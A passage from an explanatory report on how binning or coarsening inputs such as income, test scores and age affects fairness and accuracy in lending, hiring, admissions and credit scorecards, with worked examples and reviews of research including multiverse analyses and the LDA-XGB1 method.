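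They also show that group membership can predict merit better than a feature that directly affects it. Suppose applicants qualify if they have at least two of three features, and each feature is present in 90% of group A and 10% of group D. The groups are the same size, and there are places for half the applicants. If the decision-maker may look at only one fact about each person and chooses people with the first feature, 91% of those chosen are qualified. If the decision-maker chooses group A instead, 97% are qualified, although membership has no effect on merit.

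Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, note that US law prohibits lenders from basing decisions explicitly on race or gender. They cite research in which data on people's consumption identified their gender almost perfectly. A lender barred from using group membership could therefore still be tempted to use variables that track it.

Some evidence suggests that decision-makers respond to this incentive. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly where the policies took effect. Employers who could no longer see records may have relied more on race. Binning income could have a much smaller effect, because these employers lost the information about criminal records completely, whereas an income bin still conveys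 most of the information about income.

### Removing the bins can lower group B's share

The first theorem guarantees that a better ranking exists, but it may not be the ranking by exact income. Suppose the lender can fund 1,000 loans and still has 2,000 applicants. With three bins, it lends to all 650 people in the top bin and allocates the other 350 loans by lottery among the 700 people in the middle bin.

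| How the lender chooses 1,000 borrowers | Group B's share of loans | Average chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Exact incomes | 30% | 0.795 |
| Three bins | 32.5% | 0.778 |
| Three bins, with group B's $35,000 earners in their own cell | 37.3% | 0.782 |
| Three bins, each split by group | 15% | 0.780 |

The third row shows the kind of improvement the first theorem guarantees. Group B's 150 members who earn $35,000 have a 0.7 chance of repaying, so the lender ranks them right after the top bin. It then allocates the remaining 200 loans by lottery among the other 550 people in the middle bin. This does better than the plain bins on both measures, but only because the lender treats a $35,000 earner in group B better than a $35,000 earner in group A. If the law forbids that and the lender switches to exact incomes, the average chance of repaying rises and group B's share falls.

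This result holds whenever the disadvantage condition does. Group B's share of applicants is smallest at the incomes with the best repayment, so a lender that ranks by exact income gives B the smallest share of loans possible under any rule based on income alone. For a fixed number of loans, binning can raise B's share but cannot lower it. B's share would be 50% if every bin contained equal numbers from both groups. In this example, no rule based on income alone can beat the three bins on both measures.

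This is consistent with the earlier result, in which the bins halved group B's selection rate at a cutoff of 0.66. The bins did so by reducing the total number of loans from 1,000 to 650, not by worsening the ranking. With money for only 650 loans, a lender using exact incomes would also have approved just 150 people from group B. So the effect of coarse information depends partly on whether the decision-maker has a fixed number of places or a fixed standard.

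Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that a finer ranking can reduce equity. In one of their examples, merit is close to 1 for people who have both of two qualifications and close to 0 for everyone else. Members of group A have the first qualification with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8, while for group D the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. If there are just enough places for everyone with both qualifications, D gets 2.7% of the places when the ranking uses both and 10% when it uses only the first.

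Kleinberg and Mullainathan nonetheless call it misleading to conclude that simpler rules are fairer, because moving the members of D with both qualifications to the front of the simpler ranking improves both measures. This change requires using group membership. They defend that assumption partly by noting that the groups need not be legally protected ones. Many institutions already consider disadvantages linked to where applicants live or went to school.

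### Hiding information to equalise outcomes

The law school at the University of California, Berkeley, deliberately coarsened applicants' scores on the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. According to FairTest's *Hopwood, Prop. 209 Fallout Spurs Admission Reforms*, only one African American student joined the school in 1997, after affirmative action ended. The faculty then voted to ignore small differences in scores. Liang and colleagues report that administrators grouped the scores into intervals and gave the admissions committee only the intervals. The school also decided to look closely at 150 applicants from the most disadvantaged backgrounds and admit at least 30 of them, so its later enrolment figures don't show the effect of the intervals alone.

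Chan and Eyster (2000), in *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality?*, explain why a college might want coarse scores. They model an admissions office that values diversity but is not allowed to consider group membership. The office generally does best by choosing partly at random, although it then rejects some of the best candidates in both groups. The lottery in the lender's middle bin has the same effect. It gives group B 325 of the 1,000 loans, and borrowers' average chance of repaying is 0.778. A lender that could consider group membership could lend to the 325 highest earners in B and the 675 highest in A, which would raise the average to 0.793. Coarse information therefore selects weaker candidates on average than an open preference would, but it may be the only lawful substitute.

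Liang and colleagues study a regulator who controls what information a bank or hospital sees but lets it make the decisions. The regulator can ban an input, coarsen it or add noise to it, all of which they call garbling. The bank or hospital tries to minimize its errors, while the regulator may also care about the gap between two groups' error rates.

In the simplest example, half of each group qualifies. A test is always right about the first group but right only 60% of the time about the second. If the bank sees the test results, its error rates are 0% and 40%. If it doesn't, it has to guess, and both error rates are 50%. A regulator who cared only about the gap in error rates would ban the test, even though this makes decisions worse for both groups. A regulator who could treat the groups differently would do better to reverse the results for 40% of the first group, making both error rates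 40%.

Liang and colleagues generalise from this example. If the regulator can use group membership, then under mild conditions it never gains by completely banning an input that would change some decisions in each group. If it can't use group membership, a ban can be the best choice when it puts enough weight on equality. But accepting more errors in both groups to narrow the gap between them makes sense only if the inputs are "group-skewed", meaning that one group has the lower error rate under its own best rule and an error rate no higher than the other group's under the other group's best rule.

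The lending example is group-skewed. Repayment depends only on income, so the same rule is best for both groups, but its errors cost more in group B. With a cutoff of 0.66, lending to someone who defaults costs the lender $660, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs it $340. The table gives the cost of errors per applicant.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact incomes | $143.50 | $163.50 | $20.00 |
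| Three bins | $151.50 | $169.50 | $18.00 |
| Exact incomes, but refusing one in 24 of the $55,000 earners at random | $146.00 | $164.00 | $18.00 |

The bins narrow the gap by $2 but make errors more costly in both groups. The lender could narrow the gap by the same amount, at a lower cost to each group, by randomly refusing a few of its best applicants. Few people would regard that as fair to anyone, which is a reason to doubt that a smaller gap in errors is enough to justify coarsening an input.

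Real inputs may or may not be group-skewed, so each case has to be checked. Liang and colleagues looked at predictions of serious illness for 48,784 hospital patients. Under the rule that was best for Black patients, the error rate was 4.2% for them and 1.9% for white patients. Under the rule that was best for white patients, the rates were 4.9% and 1.8%, so these inputs are group-skewed. In a second dataset, on whether diabetes patients would return to hospital, the error rates for women and men were both about 39% under either rule. In that case, a regulator would have no reason to accept more errors in both groups.

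### Test-score banding in hiring

The argument for coarse scores has had the most practical influence in hiring. In 1991 the psychologists Cascio, Outtz, Zedeck and Goldstein proposed test-score banding, which treats applicants with similar scores as equally qualified. According to Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg's *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection* (1998), the purpose was to reduce adverse impact, the American term for the disproportionate exclusion of a protected group by a hiring procedure. Cascio and colleagues argued that no test is perfectly reliable, so a small difference between two scores may be measurement error. The employer can then choose among applicants in the same band on other grounds, such as job experience or ethnicity (Aguinis, 2000).

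Igou (2018), in *Adverse Impact and Utility*, gives the usual formula:

band width = *C* × *s* × √(1 − *r*) × √2

*s* is the standard deviation of the test scores, and *r* is the test's reliability, which is 1 if the scores contain no measurement error. *C* sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. The term *s*√(1 − *r*) is the standard error of a single score, and the √2 accounts for comparing two scores, each with its own error. If a test has a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the standard error is 3.16 and the band is 1.96 × 3.16 × 1.414 = 8.8 points wide.

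Suppose an employer has three jobs and seven applicants, who score 96, 94, 91, 89, 88, 87 and 86. The applicants with 91, 87 and 86 belong to group B. Hiring strictly by score would give jobs to the top three, including one from group B. With fixed bands, the first band runs from 96 down to 87.2, and the employer must hire everyone in it before going lower. Only one member of group B is in that band, so even an employer that favours the group can hire only that person from it. A sliding band moves down whenever the highest scorer leaves the list. If the employer hires the applicants with 91 and 96, the band restarts at 94 and reaches down to 85.2. The employer can then give the third job to the applicant with 87, so two of the three hires are from group B.

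The effect on adverse impact therefore depends on the width of the band and on how the employer chooses within it. Banding helps a lower-scoring group most when the test is least precise, because less precise tests have wider bands. *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* examines band width. Unless a test is highly reliable, its bands are likely to be wider than a standard deviation and to include a large proportion of the applicants. At 95% confidence, bands are wider than a standard deviation whenever reliability is below 0.87. With a very reliable test, the band may be narrower than the difference between the groups' average scores, and banding alone may then not reduce adverse impact. At a reliability of 0.95, the band in the example would shrink to 6.2 points, which is less than a difference of 10 points between group averages.

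The psychologist Frank Schmidt argued in 1991 that all banding procedures were "fatally flawed logically". For example, a fixed band from 88 to 96 treats scores of 88 and 96 as equivalent, though they are eight points apart, but treats 87 and 88 as importantly different. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* accepts that banding is inconsistent in this way, but replies that many other systems of measurement and decision-making share the problem, so it can't be a reason to reject banding alone. This is a reasonable defence against the logical objection, since even a simple pass mark has the same defect.

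The measurement-error argument for banding test scores is less successful against the objection that a difference too small to be statistically reliable is still evidence. If the reliability is 0.9, the best estimate of the true difference between applicants who score 96 and 88 is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points, not zero. An employer that wanted only the highest ability would always choose the higher scorer. The case for banding therefore rests on the value of a more diverse workforce, not on measurement error. Bowler, Gasperson and colleagues (2013) also argue that the banding formula uses the wrong standard error.

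Aguinis and colleagues support banding but criticise the formula for another reason, which is that it takes no account of job performance. Few hiring tests explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance, so two people in the same band may do the job very differently. Their alternative first calculates how far apart two performance ratings must be to differ reliably, and then uses the statistical relationship between test and performance to convert this distance into test scores. They apply it to a job interview with a top score of 5, where

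predicted performance = 114.38 + 45.41 × interview score

With *C* set to 1, two performance ratings must differ by 37.01 points to count as different, so everyone who scores between 4.19 and 5 counts as equivalent. The original formula would give a band 0.29 points wide for the same interview. Bands based on performance become wider as the test becomes less informative. If a five-point test has a correlation of only 0.2 with performance, and the performance ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the band is 4.47 points wide and includes everybody.

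Ten years after the original proposal, *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001) set out the still conflicting views of supporters and critics, along with those of neutral observers. According to a summary in Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, Zedeck and Outtz held that banding reduces adverse impact with little loss of utility (the economic value of the hiring procedure), while Schmidt maintained that it violates its own logic. Kevin Murphy thought banding inferior to making diversity an explicit criterion for selection. The lending figures support Murphy on efficiency, because an open preference gave group B as many loans as the bins did, with better repayment.

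US law limits how openly an employer can do this. From 1981, the United States Employment Service compared Black and Hispanic applicants' scores only with those of their own group, according to the National Association of Scholars' *The Score Test Rigging before Ricci*. This practice, within-group norming or race-norming, turns each score into a percentile within the applicant's group and selects the top percentiles from every group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed it by barring employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoff scores according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

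Banding can lead to the same decisions as within-group norming, even though it doesn't alter anyone's score and the bands are the same for every group. For example, a lender with 1,000 loans to make could use within-group norming and choose the 500 highest earners in each group. If it instead used three income bins and favoured group B in the middle one, it would choose the 650 people in the top bin and all 350 members of B in the middle bin. In this example, those are the same 1,000 people.

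Group B would receive 50% of the loans, and the average chance of repaying would be 0.775. With the same bins, B's share was 32.5% when the lender drew lots and 15% when it put group A first, yet the average was at most 0.780. The lender can greatly favour either group while barely lowering the average, because the bins hide differences in applicants' chances of repaying.

It is less clear whether the 1991 ban applies to preferences within a band. The Wisconsin Attorney General's *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992) considered a related practice called expanded certification, which let the state add candidates from under-represented groups to the list for a job. The opinion concluded from the legislative history that Congress had meant to stop race-norming, not expanded certification. It quoted Senator Edward Kennedy's explanation that the minimum passing score should not vary by race. On this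 reading, the ban would not prevent an employer from using the same bands for everyone. An employer that chose by race within a band would still be subject to the general rule against racial discrimination in hiring.

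## How much does binning matter beside other design choices?

In the lending examples, almost nothing changed except the bins. The designer of a real system also chooses a model, a cutoff and training data, and each choice can shift errors from one group to another. Simson and colleagues tested the binning of age and of income alongside seven other choices in a multiverse analysis. In this method from psychology, researchers list plausible options for each decision, run the analysis for every combination, and measure how much the results vary.

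### One prediction task, 61,440 models

The models use US census data to predict whether a person has public health insurance, such as Medicare or Medicaid. An agency might use these predictions to find people who need help getting insured. The data cover people under 65 with yearly incomes below $30,000.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Inputs left out | none; race; sex; both |
| Racial groups left out of the training data | none; the smallest; the two smallest; all but the two largest; "some other race" |
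| Scaling continuous inputs to a common range | no; yes |
| Age | no bins; ten-year bins; three quantile bins; four quantile bins |
| Income | no bins; $10,000 bins; three quantile bins; four quantile bins |
| Encoding of ordered categories | one-hot; ordinal |
| Model | logistic regression; elastic net (a linear model with penalties on large coefficients); random forest (an average of many trees); gradient-boosted trees |
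| Stratification of the split into training and test data | none; by insurance; by race; by both |
| Who counts as uninsured | people with a predicted chance of coverage below 0.5; the lowest 10%; the lowest 25% |

Combining the options in every possible way gives 61,440 models. Simson and colleagues scored each one by its equalized odds difference between racial groups. The true positive rate here is the share of people with public insurance whom the model correctly identifies. The scores covered the whole possible range from 0 to 1. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72% and correlated only weakly with the fairness score (0.19), so a model's accuracy was a poor guide to its fairness.

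To find out which decisions mattered, Simson and colleagues used functional ANOVA, which divides the variance of the scores among the decisions. A decision has a main effect if the average score differs between its options. Two decisions interact if the effect of one depends on the option chosen for the other. Nine decisions can produce 511 main effects and interactions, and these were the ten largest:

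| Decision or combination | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Stratification | 0.375 |
| Cutoff × stratification | 0.313 |
| Cutoff | 0.081 |
| Cutoff × inputs left out × model × stratification | 0.008 |
| Cutoff × model × stratification | 0.007 |
| Cutoff × model × income binning | 0.007 |
| Model × income binning | 0.007 |
| Inputs left out × model | 0.006 |
| Model × income binning × scaling | 0.006 |
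| Cutoff × income binning | 0.005 |

Stratification and the cutoff, alone and together, account for 77% of the variance. Income binning appears in four of the ten listed effects, always in combination with another decision, and those four add up to 2.5%. Age binning appears in none of the ten. Whether the model may use race and sex is a much more debated decision, but its two listed effects add up to only 1.4%.

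The other 501 effects account for the remaining 18.5% of the variance, and about half of them involve income binning. Income binning's total share could therefore be from 2.5% to about 21%, and age binning's from zero to 18.5%. The upper limits are unlikely, because they would require all the remaining effects that matter to involve the same variable.

### Why a small share of variance can hide a large effect

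A version of the lending example with only two design choices shows how to read these shares. The lender uses either exact incomes or three $20,000 bins, and sets its approval cutoff at 0.64 or 0.66. The table gives group B's selection rate.

| | Cutoff 0.64 | Cutoff 0.66 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bins | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Three bins | 50% | 15% | 32.5% |
| Average | 40% | 22.5% | 31.25% |

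Binning's main effect accounts for only 1% of the variance because the two binning options have almost the same average. The cutoff's main effect and the interaction between binning and the cutoff account for 49.5% each. But the cutoff makes no difference without bins, so someone who looked only at the main effects would blame the cutoff for a problem that exists only because of the bins.

In the census study, the interaction between income binning and the cutoff accounts for only 0.5% of the variance, so the average fairness score showed no change this large. However, the equalized odds difference can miss such a change. Among these four lending systems, it varies only from 0.356 to 0.379, a variance of about 0.00009. If the systems belonged to a larger multiverse whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the total variance would be 0.04, and the variance among the four would be about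 0.2% of that. Binning would look trivial by this measure, even though it can halve the number of loans to group B.

Averaging over thousands of models can also hide large effects in a few of them. With the same standard deviation of 0.2, a 2.5% share of the variance could mean that binning typically shifts every model's score by 0.03, or that it shifts one model in twenty by 0.14 and the rest not at all. A designer who deploys a single model needs to know how much binning shifts that model's score.

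### How far the census results can be trusted

Simson and colleagues note that the importance of stratification is surprising. Stratifying by insurance status, for example, ensures that the training and test data contain the same proportion of insured people, but in a large dataset, a random split would make the proportions nearly equal anyway.

The likely explanation is that some of the racial groups are tiny. The study compares nine groups, which makes 36 pairs, and each model's score is the widest gap between any two groups. The smallest group makes up about 0.01% of the data, which would be five people in a test set of 50,000. If two of them had public insurance, the group's true positive rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and changing the prediction for one of those two would move it by 50 percentage points. Each way of splitting the data puts different people in the test set, so part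 of the effect of "stratification" may be chance.

Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis five times with different random seeds, and each decision's importance stayed similar. The ranking is therefore stable, but chance could still explain stratification's large share. In every repetition, the four stratification options would again produce four different test sets, and scores would differ between them because of the tiny groups.

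If a group of five people sets the widest gap, binning could widen the gap between Black and white people by ten points without changing the score. Dividing by a variance that comes largely from tiny groups also makes every other decision look less important. Limiting the study to groups with, say, at least 1,000 people in the test set might show that binning accounts for a much larger share of the variance, or confirm that it matters little.

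The sample also limits what the bins can do. All incomes are below $30,000, so there are only three $10,000 bins, nearly as coarse as three quantile bins. The sample has no long upper tail, so it can't be used to test how one very high income stretches fixed-width bins. The study therefore compares exact incomes with three or four bins, and provides little evidence on how fixed-width and quantile schemes differ. For age, the cut at 65 removes the point at which most Americans become eligible for Medicare, which a bin from 60 to 69 would otherwise have straddled.

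Two of the three cutoffs label a fixed percentage of people as uninsured. With those cutoffs, binning can change who gets the label but can hardly change how many people do, as in the case where the lender had money for 1,000 loans. Only with the 0.5 cutoff could binning change the number much, as it did in the lending example when an entire bin of 700 people lost or gained approval at once.

Some of the effect of binning may come from using each model's default software settings. An income of $25,000 is a huge number beside inputs that are either 0 or 1, and this can prevent a logistic regression from fitting well with default settings. Both scaling and binning solve the problem. That would explain why model type, income binning and scaling interact, and it would mean that scaling alone could provide part of binning's apparent benefit. By default, scikit-learn lets the trees in a random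 forest keep splitting until they fit the training data very closely, and bins leave fewer places to split. A designer who tuned the forest might see less effect from binning.

The paper does not report which binning option gave the smallest gaps, but Simson and colleagues have released the full results and a website for exploring the models. The 61,440 models form 15,360 sets of four that differ only in how they treat income, so an analyst could find out by comparing the scores within each set and counting how often $10,000 bins did better than exact incomes. The website also offers the difference in selection rates as a fairness measure, which would help show whether the low importance of binning depends on the use of equalized odds.

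A random sample of a few hundred models can identify the dominant decisions but is too small to rank minor ones such as binning. When Simson and colleagues repeated their analysis on 1% of the models, the estimated shares had a correlation of 0.996 with the full results, because a few large effects dominate that figure. The correlation between the *ranks* of the effects was only 0.53. It rose to 0.94 with 20% of the models.

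### Evaluation can matter more than design

Simson and colleagues also scored every model in 28 ways, without changing its predictions. They compared either all nine racial groups with one another or white people with everyone else. They also varied whether the test data included the groups left out of training, and used seven test populations, such as everyone, only US citizens, or only San Francisco residents. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart.

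One of these models used four quantile bins for age and $10,000 bins for income. Its equalized odds difference was 0.638 under the study's standard evaluation and 0 under another. A company could therefore change its bins and its evaluation together and report an improvement that has nothing to do with the bins. Simson and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "fairness hacking".

Comparing white people with everyone else reduces the noise from very small groups, but Simson and colleagues found that it consistently hides unequal treatment of particular minorities. When testing the effect of binning, it seems better to keep the groups separate and report the number of people behind each error rate, so that readers can see whether a change in the bins affected many people or only a few.

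Published research often doesn't report how variables were binned. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) describes a review of fairness research that found poor documentation of data preparation. The papers that did give details differed considerably in their methods. Two studies of the same dataset may therefore reach different results on fairness because they used different bins without reporting them.

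### Evidence from jobs and mortgages

Experiments on anonymised data and on a German credit dataset also regroup ages or incomes, to protect privacy or to give every bin the same mix of people. Research on jobseekers and mortgages is less direct evidence, but it helps show whether the census ranking is likely to hold elsewhere.

In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) built 900 versions of a model that predicts long-term unemployment in Germany. The decisions they varied included scaling but not binning. They measured how uncertain each model was, rather than gaps in error rates. Their method gives each person a set of possible outcomes, chosen to contain the true outcome about 90% of the time. The set usually needs only one outcome per person if the model is confident, and more if it is uncertain.

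When the outcome was whether someone stayed unemployed for a year, the choice of model explained 31% of the variance in average set size, scaling explained 19%, and the interaction between the two explained another 17%. In the census study, scaling appeared in only one of the ten largest effects, with a share of 0.6%. The two studies measure different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that a routine step can be negligible in one multiverse and important in another. Simson and colleagues make no general claim about which decisions matter most, since they studied only one task.

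*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) examines the related question of who benefits when a model can follow the data more closely. It uses both logistic regression and machine learning to predict mortgage defaults from US administrative data. Goldsmith-Pinkham reports that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the introduction of machine learning.

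Such a result has two possible causes. A more flexible model can better fit the true relationship between, say, income and default, which may raise the predicted risk for some groups more than others. It can also infer a borrower's race from a combination of permitted inputs. According to a column on VoxEU, the researchers separated these effects by first adding race to a logistic regression, then replacing that model with a random forest that also had race as an input. The second step shows the effect of flexibility, since neither model has to infer race.

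Binning could affect lending in both ways, because one-hot bins make a logistic regression more flexible but also remove detail that might help to reveal a borrower's race. The added flexibility helped group B in the lending example with curved repayment, but the mortgage result shows that a better fit won't always favour the disadvantaged group. That result is only indirect evidence about bins, because a random forest can also learn how inputs work in combination, which a logistic regression with binned inputs can do only if its designer adds the combinations. An analyst could apply the same two-step method to binning by adding race to the model before adding the bins.

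### Binning the outcome instead of a predictor

Binning the outcome, as UCI Adult does with income, changes what the model predicts. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *General procedure to measure fairness in regression problems*, used 11 datasets to test four ways of splitting an outcome in two: at the mean, at the median, at a threshold from earlier research, or with k-means, a clustering algorithm. They then trained a decision tree and measured the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The table gives the size of that difference in percentage points for six of the datasets. The last column gives the average over repeated tests of the research threshold.

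| Outcome and groups | Mean | Median | K-means | Research threshold | Research threshold, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local crime rate, by race | 63.2 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 46.7 | 45.3 |
| Cocaine use, by sex | 5.0 | 18.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| Insurance charges, by sex | 9.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Severity of Parkinson's disease, by sex | 13.2 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Law students' undergraduate grades, by race | 10.7 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 11.7 | 18.2 |
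| Older adults' mistakes, by sex | 33.3 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 33.0 |

Some of these differences are noise. The dataset on older adults has only 70 people, and repeating the test with the same threshold cut the gap from 61 points to 33. The cocaine result is more credible, because repeating the test gave a figure close to the original. The two cocaine thresholds measure different things, so neither gap between men and women is wrong. Splitting at the median separates people who have never used cocaine from everyone else, and gives a gap of about 18 points. The research threshold separates people who have used it in the past year from everyone else, and gives a gap of about 10 points.

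Suárez Ferreira and colleagues treat a gap of up to 10 points as fair. In five of the 11 datasets, whether the gap meets that standard depends on how they split the outcome. The choice of model can matter even more. For the law students, with the research threshold, the gap averaged 18 points with a decision tree and 59 with logistic regression. Overall, it made no significant difference whether they split the outcome before training or predicted the original number and split the predictions afterwards. An analyst can avoid the split by comparing the groups' average predicted values, but there is no agreed limit for how large a difference counts as fair.

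## What does binning do in credit scorecards, and what does the law say about age bands?

A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for each variable, such as income or time in a job, and adds them up. The points are listed in a table, so every continuous variable has to be binned. Lenders have built scorecards this way for decades. In the United States, the law restricts how many points they can give to an age group.

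### How lenders build a scorecard

A lender starts with past loans whose outcomes it knows. It divides each variable into many narrow bins, then merges neighbouring bins that have similar repayment rates or hold too few people. Supervised binning software can automate the merging.

The lender then calculates each bin's weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(bin's share of all repayers / bin's share of all defaulters)

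In the lending example, 245 of the 1,300 repayers and 105 of the 700 defaulters earn $35,000. Those shares are 18.8% and 15%, so the weight of evidence is 0.23. A weight of zero means the bin's members repay at the average rate, and a positive weight means they repay at a higher rate.

The weights of evidence replace the raw values as inputs to a logistic regression:

log-odds of repaying = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub> × *W*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> × *W*<sub>2</sub> + …

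If income is the only variable, its coefficient is 1 and *a* is the log-odds for the average applicant. Coefficients are usually smaller when several variables carry overlapping information. Like ordinal encoding, this method needs only one number per variable, but the repayment data determine the distances between bins.

To get points, the lender multiplies each bin's contribution to the log-odds by a constant. If 20 points should double the odds of repayment, the constant is 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9. The table gives the results for the lending example, with income as the only variable.

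| Income | Weight of evidence, six bins | Points, six bins | Weight of evidence, three bins | Points, three bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | −1.02 | −30 | −0.80 | −23 |
| $15,000 | −0.62 | −18 | −0.80 | −23 |
| $25,000 | −0.21 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| $35,000 | 0.23 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| $45,000 | 0.77 | 22 | 1.09 | 31 |
| $55,000 | 1.58 | 46 | 1.09 | 31 |

If the average applicant scores 500, an approval cutoff of 0.64 is about 499 points and a cutoff of 0.66 is about 501. All 700 people in the middle bin score exactly 500, so they are all approved at the lower cutoff and all rejected at the higher one.

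Lenders choose which variables to keep partly by their information value:

information value = Σ (share of repayers − share of defaulters) × weight of evidence

The sum runs over the variable's bins. With six bins, income has an information value of 0.61. *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* (Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual guide: a variable below 0.02 has little or no predictive power, one from 0.02 to 0.1 is weak, one from 0.1 to 0.3 is moderate, and anything higher is highly predictive. These labels are conventions. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) uses the same boundaries but calls 0.02 to 0.1 medium and 0.1 to 0.3 strong. It also warns that very narrow bins can produce a high information value from noise alone.

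### Monotone bins and reasons for refusal

Lenders usually want monotone bins, where points only rise or only fall as the variable increases. A scorecard that gave $35,000 earners fewer points than $25,000 earners would be hard to defend, and an applicant could lose a loan by getting a raise. Small samples easily produce such reversals. Suppose the true chance of repaying is 0.7 for $35,000 earners and 0.6 for $25,000 earners. If the lender had records for only 35 people at each income, the $35,000 earners would still appear to be the worse risk about one time in six. Merging the two bins or forcing points to rise with income removes the reversal.

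Monotone bins also make refusals easier to explain. US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. One common method is to compare the applicant's points on each variable with the maximum and report the largest shortfalls. If income bins are monotone, "income too low" is a truthful reason, and small changes in income rarely alter it.

The choice of bins can still change the main reason for refusal. An applicant earning $25,000 falls 52 points short of the maximum for income on the six-bin scorecard but 31 points short on the three-bin one. If the same applicant falls 40 points short on credit history, the main reason is income on the six-bin scorecard and credit history on the three-bin one.

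Monotone constraints make a model easier to explain, and there is a little evidence on whether they affect fairness. Pangia and colleagues added them to models for two datasets, simulated credit applications and the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. They measured fairness by the ratio of two racial groups' selection rates. On the credit data, the constraints raised this ratio from 0.61 to 0.62 and the AUC from 0.818 to 0.830. On COMPAS, they widened the gap between the groups, lowering the ratio from 0.59 to 0.55, and left the AUC almost unchanged.

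### How much a binned variable reveals about group membership

The formula for information value works for any two sets of people. Lenders already use it, under the name population stability index, to check whether new applicants resemble earlier ones. Sudjianto and Burakov show that both measures are what statisticians call the Jeffreys divergence. If the two sets are groups A and B instead of repayers and defaulters, the formula measures how well a binned variable separates the groups.

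In the lending example, income separates the groups better than it separates repayers from defaulters. The last column gives group B's selection rate at a cutoff of 0.66.

| Income bins | Information value for repayment | Information value for group | Selection rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six bins (exact incomes) | 0.61 | 0.95 | 30% |
| Three $20,000 bins | 0.53 | 0.84 | 15% |
| Two equal-frequency bins | 0.43 | 0.68 | 30% |

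Merging bins cannot raise either information value, and here it lowers both by similar proportions. Going from six bins to three removes 13% of the information about repayment and 11% of the information about group membership. With two bins, the losses are 30% and 28%.

Sudjianto and Burakov suggest that limiting the number of bins acts as an "implicit fairness regularizer", because coarse bins reveal less about a protected attribute. The table gives a reason for caution, since the three bins reveal less about group membership than exact incomes do but halve group B's approvals. The two bins reveal the least and leave approvals unchanged. Information value averages over the whole range of incomes, whereas approvals depend on how incomes near the cutoff are binned.

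### LDA-XGB1

Pangia and colleagues use both information values to choose cut points. The "LDA" in their method's name, LDA-XGB1, stands for "less discriminatory alternative", a legal term for a policy that serves the same business purpose with a smaller effect on a protected group.

The method first fits gradient-boosted trees that each split one variable at one threshold, such as an income of $30,000. These splits define narrow starting bins. For each variable, an optimiser then merges neighbouring bins to maximise the information value for the outcome, while keeping the information value for the protected group below a limit. Finally, a logistic regression assigns a value to each merged bin. Race and sex are not inputs to the model, but the method needs data on race to choose the bins.

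In the lending example, the procedure can have a perverse result. Suppose the limit on the group information value is 0.92, just below the 0.95 for exact incomes. The best solution merges the $5,000 and $15,000 bins, which loses the least information about repayment (0.015) and lowers the group information value to 0.91. But as in the earlier example, the $15,000 earners then no longer get loans at a cutoff of 0.46, and the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's falls from 0.79 to 0.59.

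In the published tests, tighter limits generally narrowed the gap between racial groups. The table gives results on data the researchers held back from training.

| Dataset | Limit on group information value | Ratio of selection rates | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated credit | None (monotone baseline) | 0.62 | 0.830 |
| Simulated credit | 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.801 |
| Simulated credit | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.788 |
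| Simulated credit | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.775 |
| COMPAS | None (monotone baseline) | 0.55 | 0.732 |
| COMPAS | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.724 |
| COMPAS | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.704 |
| COMPAS | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.590 |

The credit results look good, but the simulated data are unusually favourable to the method. The limit on group information value starts to matter between 4 and 3, so at least one variable must have a value above 3. A variable with two bins would reach 3 if 88% of one group were in the upper bin and 88% of the other in the lower bin. Coarsening such a variable removes a lot of information about race, and the other variables evidently predicted well enough to keep the AUC at 0.775.

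Of the two datasets, only COMPAS is real, and the method does much worse on it. Even with the strictest limits, the ratio is 0.71 and the AUC is not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The same model had a ratio of 0.84 on the training data, so a developer who checked only those data would have thought it met the 0.8 minimum that many lenders treat as acceptable.

Tightening the limit from 0.14 to 0.09 made the COMPAS ratio slightly worse, probably because the limit applies to each variable separately, and several weak predictors of race can together predict it well. Merging a variable's bins also doesn't necessarily reduce its influence, because a logistic regression can still give two wide bins very different points. Pangia and colleagues want variables that separate the groups to play a minimal role, yet in the credit model with a limit of 1.0, mortgage size became substantially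 more important after its bins were merged.

The results are also weaker because Pangia and colleagues split each dataset into training and test data only once, and chose the credit model's limit by looking at its test results. On COMPAS, a positive prediction means that a defendant is expected to reoffend. Their formula compares positive predictions, so it would measure how often the groups receive the *unfavourable* result, and it is hard to know what a higher ratio means for those defendants.

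### The 2025 information-theoretic framework

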